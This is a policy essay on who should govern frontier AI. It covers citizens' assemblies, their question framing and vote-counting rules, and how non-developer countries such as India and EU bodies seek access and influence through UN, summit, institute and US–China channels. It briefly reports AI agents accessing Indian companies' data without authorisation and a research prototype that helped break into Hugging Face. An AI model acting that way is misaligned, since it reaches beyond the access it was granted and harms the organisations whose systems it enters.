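President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of the French climate convention of 2019–20 "without filter". Its 150 members met for seven long weekends and made 149 proposals. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which argues for putting assemblies in charge of AI, says that France has implemented more than 60% of them. But when the members met again in 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. The share of proposals implemented can be high even when the boldest ones are dropped or weakened.

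A sponsor can make it harder to use an assembly as cover by committing itself before it knows the result. A developer might promise that if two-thirds of an assembly want a stricter limit, it will either adopt the limit or delay its next release by 60 days and publish its reasons. It would still have the final say, but ignoring the assembly would cost it two months of sales. *Democratic AI is Possible (2024)* offers a framework for judging how democratic such efforts are, which would help outsiders compare companies' promises.

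An assembly can also report to someone other than the developer. Neblo, Esterling and Lazer (2026), in *From Participatory Experiments to Democratic Infrastructure*, want reformers to build public deliberation into existing representative institutions before running more experiments. For AI, a legislature could commission an assembly on acceptable risk and require the regulator to answer it. Voters could then blame somebody for a bad answer. This would be harder if a company had commissioned the assembly and pointed to its approval when something went wrong.

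### Who writes the question?

The sponsor usually chooses the question, the witnesses and the options, so it can influence the result without lying to anyone. In the risk-ranking exercise, people preferred the participants' own statements to everything the organisers had supplied, which shows how much the public can add. Even there, the opening words presupposed that developers would keep building AI and that the task was to make it safe.

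The usual remedies are to hire an independent organiser, have people with opposing views approve the briefing papers, and let members call their own witnesses and add options. These work fairly well against a biased selection of facts, but less well against a question that is too narrow, because members have only a few days and tend to answer the question they were asked.

The way organisers count votes can matter as much as the question they ask. Suppose 150 members each have to state the highest yearly chance they could accept of an accident that kills 1,000 people.

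| Highest yearly chance a member would accept | Members |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 55 |
| 1 in a million | 35 |

The middle member would accept 1 in 100,000. If the organisers take the average instead, the 20 most tolerant members raise the limit to about 1 in 6,100. If they require a limit that at least 80% of members can accept, it becomes 1 in a million, because only 115 of the 150 would accept 1 in 100,000. The same votes can give limits that differ more than a hundredfold, so the organisers should publish the counting rule before the vote and should not let a developer choose it. I would use the middle member's answer, since a few extreme votes can't move it far.

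### Can laypeople judge the evidence?

Even if an assembly leaves the estimates of risk to experts, its members may have to decide which experts to believe.

A dispute over genetic engineering in 1976 gives some reason for optimism. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research that moved genes between species. The mayor feared a plague, and leading scientists argued on both sides. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes how the city set up a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research with safeguards much like the ones scientists had recommended at a conference the year before.

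The city chose these residents itself, so the case is evidence about what laypeople can learn, not about choosing people by lottery. Cambridge had reason to convene the board even though it ended up agreeing with the scientists. Nobody could have known that it would agree, and residents had good reason to want a verdict from people whose careers didn't depend on the laboratory. Observer also credits the city's clear rules with attracting the biotechnology industry. They may have helped, but having Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology nearby must have helped too.

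The Cambridge board could ask what would happen if particular bacteria escaped from a particular building. An assembly on frontier AI would have a harder task in one respect, because experts disagree enormously about the chance of human extinction and a few weekends of hearings wouldn't settle who was right. It could still recommend the highest risk of extinction that anyone should be allowed to take, and who must prove that a model stays within that limit. Who should bear the burden of proof is a question of value, which an assembly is well able to answer. Wide disagreement among experts would count against release if developers had to prove that a model was within the limit, and in favour of release if regulators had to prove that it wasn't.

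### A few hundred people and 8 billion

Random sampling works as well for the whole world as for one country, so the difficulties of a global assembly are practical and political. Members need interpreters, time off work and enough freedom to say what they think.

The first Global Assembly is the one serious attempt so far. Democracy Without Borders recounts that it met alongside the United Nations climate conference of 2021, with an endorsement from the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres. Its core had 100 members, so each stood for about 80 million people and many countries had no member. The endorsement did not oblige the governments at the conference to respond to the assembly. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent successor that would begin with climate and might later consider AI. Campaigners also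 want a citizens' track in the UN's talks on AI.

Tang concedes that even an assembly of 10,000 would leave most people uninvited, and wants local meetings where others can contribute. AI may make this cheaper. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI could let far more than the usual tens or hundreds of people take part in small-group discussion. Some researchers have tried to replace citizens with simulations. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise this in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. They are right, because officials can't learn anything from a simulated resident that was missing from its programming and training data.

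Another criticism is that assemblies usually dissolve after they report. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers pay too much attention to lotteries and deliberation and too little to the lasting groups through which people act together. A trade union or a patients' association can remember a broken promise and organise against the company that broke it. This is a good reason to include such groups as witnesses and let them press for an answer afterwards. But they speak for their own members, and most people at risk from a frontier model don't belong to any group that follows it.

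### General limits and urgent releases

Assemblies are slow. Even if members met every week, the French convention's seven weekends would not fit into the 30 days that the June executive order gives the American government to examine a model. Recruiting members and teaching them the subject would take more time. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* finds some merit in slowing decisions down enough to take safety into account. That is sensible for a rule that will last for years, but less so when a developer has to fix a faulty safeguard the same day.

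A permanent assembly could respond more quickly, because members who already knew the subject could meet again at short notice. Chwalisz helped to design the first such assemblies, in Paris and Brussels. But if members met before every release, they would need to see secret test results, and developers would soon know whom to lobby. Regularly replacing members by lot would reduce the lobbying, but the newcomers would have to be taught the subject.

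*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) recommends using assemblies to work out what a society values and how much risk it will accept in return, since this doesn't require them to diagnose an urgent technical problem. An assembly could decide trade-offs that recur with every model, such as what limit to set for accidents that kill 1,000 people, whether a thousand deaths in one town are worse than a thousand spread across the world, and whether hospitals should get a restricted model before banks.

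A regulator could apply the assembly's limit to each model, as British inspectors apply safety limits to reactors, even if a developer wanted to release the model four days after finishing its tests. The regulator couldn't ask 150 people to read the test results in that time, and it shouldn't try, because they would have to trust whoever summarised the results for them.

If the model can do something the assembly never discussed, the regulator will have to decide without the assembly's guidance. The assembly can prepare for this by recommending a default, such as holding back any model with a dangerous new ability until the regulator has publicly explained why it should be released. At its next meeting, the assembly can review what the regulator decided, with the evidence available and no release waiting on the review.

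## How can countries without a frontier developer be heard?

A regulator can apply a limit set by a citizens' assembly only to developers it has power over. Nearly all of the most capable models come from American and Chinese companies, so the American and Chinese governments can order changes, while other governments can only request them. The models, and the criminals who misuse them, can reach almost any country with an internet connection. A hospital administrator in Nairobi can vote for the government that regulates Kenyan hospitals, but that government has no frontier developer to regulate.

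### What other governments asked for in 2026

In April, when Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, India's finance minister warned the country's banks about the model. The Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* reports that Indian officials then asked the US government and Anthropic for equitable access, so that the country's critical infrastructure would not be left exposed. They also wanted Anthropic to host its models in India, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*.

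In June, the American government ordered the suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which gave India another reason to worry. Financial Express' *US allows Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for ‘trusted partners’* says India asked Washington for an assurance that it would not block advanced models without warning. India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said officials came away with the impression that trusted countries would have stable access, but that impression is much weaker than a promise. The list of approved organisations was also secret.

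In July, while Krishnan was still negotiating, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, was practising on other models that it thought were 60 to 70% as capable as Mythos, Business Standard's *Access to Mythos a priority, but India using other AI models too* reports. CERT-In eventually got Mythos but ran only small experiments, because it didn't want to send sensitive government data to a model on servers it didn't control, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. Hosting the model in India would solve that problem but create another for Anthropic, since anyone who stole the model from an Indian data centre might be able to remove its safeguards.

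CERT-In had also revealed that AI agents had accessed Indian companies' data without authorisation. The Indian Express identified the agents as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. India therefore had a complaint against the companies it was asking for help, and a government in that position may hesitate to complain loudly.

The European Union had more bargaining power but also had to wait. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to Mythos. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. After the American order later that month, ENISA could not get access, although the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept their access to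 Mythos Preview (Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*).

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agency did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The British government's AI Security Institute had been able to test Mythos months earlier.

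India and the EU mostly asked to use or test a model, not to have a say in its release. But access can help a government argue its case later. If ENISA thinks a model is too dangerous to sell in Europe, it can now cite its own tests instead of Anthropic's.

### Where governments can meet

Governments can also try to influence developers through international bodies, but none of the main ones can set a binding threshold or stop a release.

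| Channel | Who belongs | What it does | Power over thresholds or releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from every region | Assesses the evidence on AI | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states, with companies and civil society attending | Discusses AI governance | None |
| AI summits | Governments and others the host invites | Produce declarations and voluntary promises | Companies promised thresholds at one summit |
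| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Ten founding members | Develops shared ways of testing models | None, though some members test models before release |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Discusses risks and plans an alert system | None announced, though each government can restrict its own developers |

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives governments expert advice that does not come from a developer. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a UN press release, says that the panel's members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve as individuals, independent of any government or company. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. In its preliminary report, published about a week before the Global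 Dialogue, the panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

The panel's reviews of existing research are most useful to countries that can't afford their own experts. But the panel does not prescribe policy, so it can describe a danger without saying how much of it a developer may impose. It also cannot make a developer hand over an unreleased model. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the panel's warning that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act.

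The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states and calls the Dialogue the first universal forum on AI governance with a mandate from the UN General Assembly. Kenya has the same standing there as the United States. But three-minute speeches from 170 governments would take eight and a half hours, most of a two-day meeting.

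The governments did not agree on what the Dialogue was for. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements from Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay said in their statements that they wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law. The governments offered few ideas about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security. Wider access to the technology was the most common theme and seemed the most likely to produce commitments.

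According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), the Dialogue closed with a call for inclusive, beneficial and collaborative governance. The call is so broad that hardly any government would object to it, but for the same reason it gives developers little guidance. Governments would have found it far harder to agree on a limit on biological risk.

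The Dialogue will next meet in New York in May 2027. In the three months after the Geneva session, OpenAI released one frontier model and shelved another. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told governments not to wait for the next session. Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, reports that she believed groups of countries could act before all 193 members agreed, as they had on climate change. Such a group could, for example, adopt a common rule on reporting incidents and invite others to join.

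### Summits and testing institutes

Governments have also met at a series of AI summits, beginning at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The United States and China signed a declaration there acknowledging that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, companies promised to set thresholds, and ministers from more than two dozen governments agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks.

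That was the closest the summits came to letting other countries help set a threshold. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, focused more on investment and wide access. Its final statement contained no risk thresholds, and the United States and Britain did not sign it. Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but it was voluntary and very general.

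The host of each AI summit strongly influences who attends and what they discuss. Hosting gave India a chance to put developing countries' concerns at the centre, which it could not have done as a guest. But the next host can drop those concerns, and the summits have no permanent staff to check whether anyone kept the promises made in Seoul.

The network of AI safety and security institutes is more technical. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 with government bodies from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, along with the European Commission. The members have run joint tests, some in Swahili and other languages that English-speaking evaluators might neglect. Developers can use the results because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili.

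Kenya was the only African founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and neither India nor China was a founder. Membership also doesn't entitle an institute to test a developer's unreleased models. The British institute can test them because it has the staff and developers have agreed to give it access. Kenya can learn British testing methods through the network and still lack access to the models.

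The network could help more if the institutes with early access warned the others about serious findings before a release. The British institute published its result on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks only after the release had begun. An earlier, confidential warning would have given other governments time to alert their hospitals or object to OpenAI. The British institute would need developers' permission to share such findings, and developers might allow less testing if they expected the results to reach ten governments.

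### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The two governments with the most power over developers have begun to talk. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces their high-level discussions of AI's dangers to a meeting near San Francisco in 2023. People who attended follow-up talks in Switzerland the next year said the Chinese side treated American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. In November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until Mythos alarmed both governments.

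In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose.

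Those details will be hard to settle. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A hotline would not have helped in the first days after the Hugging Face attack, because US officials could not have reported what OpenAI itself didn't know.

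On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control and for closer coordination on its risks.

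None of this sets a limit for a developer. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so he seems unlikely to accept a limit set by a wider group of countries. He and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

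The channel between Washington and Beijing also leaves out other countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on incidents such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the hospital is in Nairobi, an alert from Washington to Beijing would not help its patients. The other G20 members could ask the two governments to warn any country whose systems an incident has reached. This would take little extra work, since the two governments would already have the information.

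### Is it enough for governments to speak?

Some people think governments should speak for those affected. Unlike a charity or a group chosen by lot, a government can sign a treaty and enforce it at home. In a democracy, voters can also remove leaders who bargain badly.

Supporters of small negotiations add that wider ones are too slow. Baerbock told an audience in Geneva that agreement among all 193 UN members was "almost impossible". If each government independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, two would both accept it 98% of the time, but all 193 would accept it only about 14% of the time. The UN does not need unanimity for most resolutions, but a limit on frontier AI would achieve little if the United States or China rejected it.

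An agreement between two powers can also help people who had no part in it. Everyone is safer if the United States and China avoid a war that a misunderstood AI attack might have started. Under the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to the people bound by a decision, a Kenyan has little ground for complaint about a hotline between the two countries, because it imposes no obligations on her.

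Her complaint is much stronger if the two powers agree on a risk threshold. Suppose they accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster, and most of the possible victims live elsewhere. The two governments would be risking other people's lives for their own benefit. They could also agree to share the most capable models only with their allies, which would leave Kenyan hospitals using older tools to defend themselves against better-equipped criminals.

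Nuclear testing is a partial precedent. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to tests in 1954, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did not agree to ban them in the atmosphere until 1963. They negotiated the treaty among themselves and then opened it to other countries, and more than 100 joined. A small group reached an agreement that helped nearly everybody, but it took nine years after Nehru's call, and people downwind of the tests were exposed to fallout in the meantime.

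Others doubt that governments speak for the people most at risk. An authoritarian government may want a model that finds software flaws so that it can spy on its journalists. Giving that government access, or a vote on who gets access, could endanger the people it claims to represent. Giving every government one vote would also give people very unequal influence. Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants and India has more than 1.4 billion, so a Tuvaluan would have over 100,000 times the weight of an Indian.

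The consultation before the Global Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, offers some evidence that governments have different priorities from other groups. Governments were the only kind of participant to put capacity-building (help with the skills and equipment to use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. But those other groups may not represent the public either, because people who write to the UN are not a random sample of it. A government may reasonably give priority to capacity-building if most of its citizens have never used AI, and a Kenyan without a doctor might agree.

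Even UN bodies sometimes leave out the people who could settle such questions. During the same week in Geneva, the UN launched an AI for Good Global Commission with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. Stokel-Walker reports that none came from civil society or universities. Sonia Livingstone, who studies child safety at the London School of Economics, objected that organisations working with vulnerable people are the first to hear from people harmed by AI. The commission's task is to widen access to AI, so its membership matters less than it would if the commission set limits on risk. It still matters, because people who lack access know best why they lack it.

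A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants to bring the public directly into the UN talks. It asks for international AI governance to include community assemblies and global citizen deliberation. It also wants communities that make decisions about AI to hear from everyone affected, which is close to the broadest form of the all-affected principle. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India and Ugandan Women in AI. The campaign published a white paper during the Geneva meetings and, at the end of July, recommendations for the next Dialogue. In September it ran workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

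Local assemblies could reach people who will never attend a conference in Geneva. A meeting in a Kenyan town could find out whether residents worry more about fraud, lost jobs or having no AI at all, and if the UN published the answer, the Kenyan delegation would find it harder to ignore. But the proposal ties these assemblies to a forum that has no power over releases. Even a perfect citizens' track would influence only what governments say there, unless some of those governments used their own laws or markets to act on what people said.

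### Using a market as leverage

The EU can influence American developers without a formal role in US policymaking because those developers want to sell to Europeans. In May, IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quoted a Commission spokesperson's warning that once its enforcement powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". ENISA had access to Mythos by September.

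The Commission has not said whether pressure produced the agreement, so the law's effect is uncertain. Anthropic had already offered access in June, but the American order then got in the way. The two sides also had to negotiate terms, including how far Anthropic could see into EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. OpenAI offered the Commission a new model in May, before the powers began, and gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The coming law may have encouraged both companies, but so may the wish to look more helpful than a competitor.

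A country's market leverage depends heavily on the size of its market. Suppose a developer makes a yearly profit, before testing costs, of $10 billion in the EU and $50 million in a small country. If each requires its own safety test costing $100 million a year, the developer will pay for the EU's test and leave the small country. If four countries of that size accept one shared test, they are together worth $200 million a year, and the developer has a reason to stay.

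Smaller countries could therefore gain by copying one another's requirements, or the EU's. They might also benefit from European rules without doing anything, if developers find it cheaper to sell one version that meets those rules everywhere. But developers already offer different versions to different customers, so they could limit the extra safeguards to Europe. And even if a European rule benefits Kenyans, they have no say in what it requires.

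Even the EU has reasons to use this power cautiously. The Next Web reports that the AI Office began enforcement with 36 people, and that the United States increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade dispute. Europe also wants access to the models. If the Commission bans a model, European companies lose a tool for finding flaws in their software, while a criminal in another country can still use the model to attack them. Removing a model from a market protects people there from its bad advice much better than from attacks carried out with it.

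A government also can't use a sales ban to influence the handling of a model that the developer doesn't want to sell, such as the research prototype that helped break into Hugging Face.
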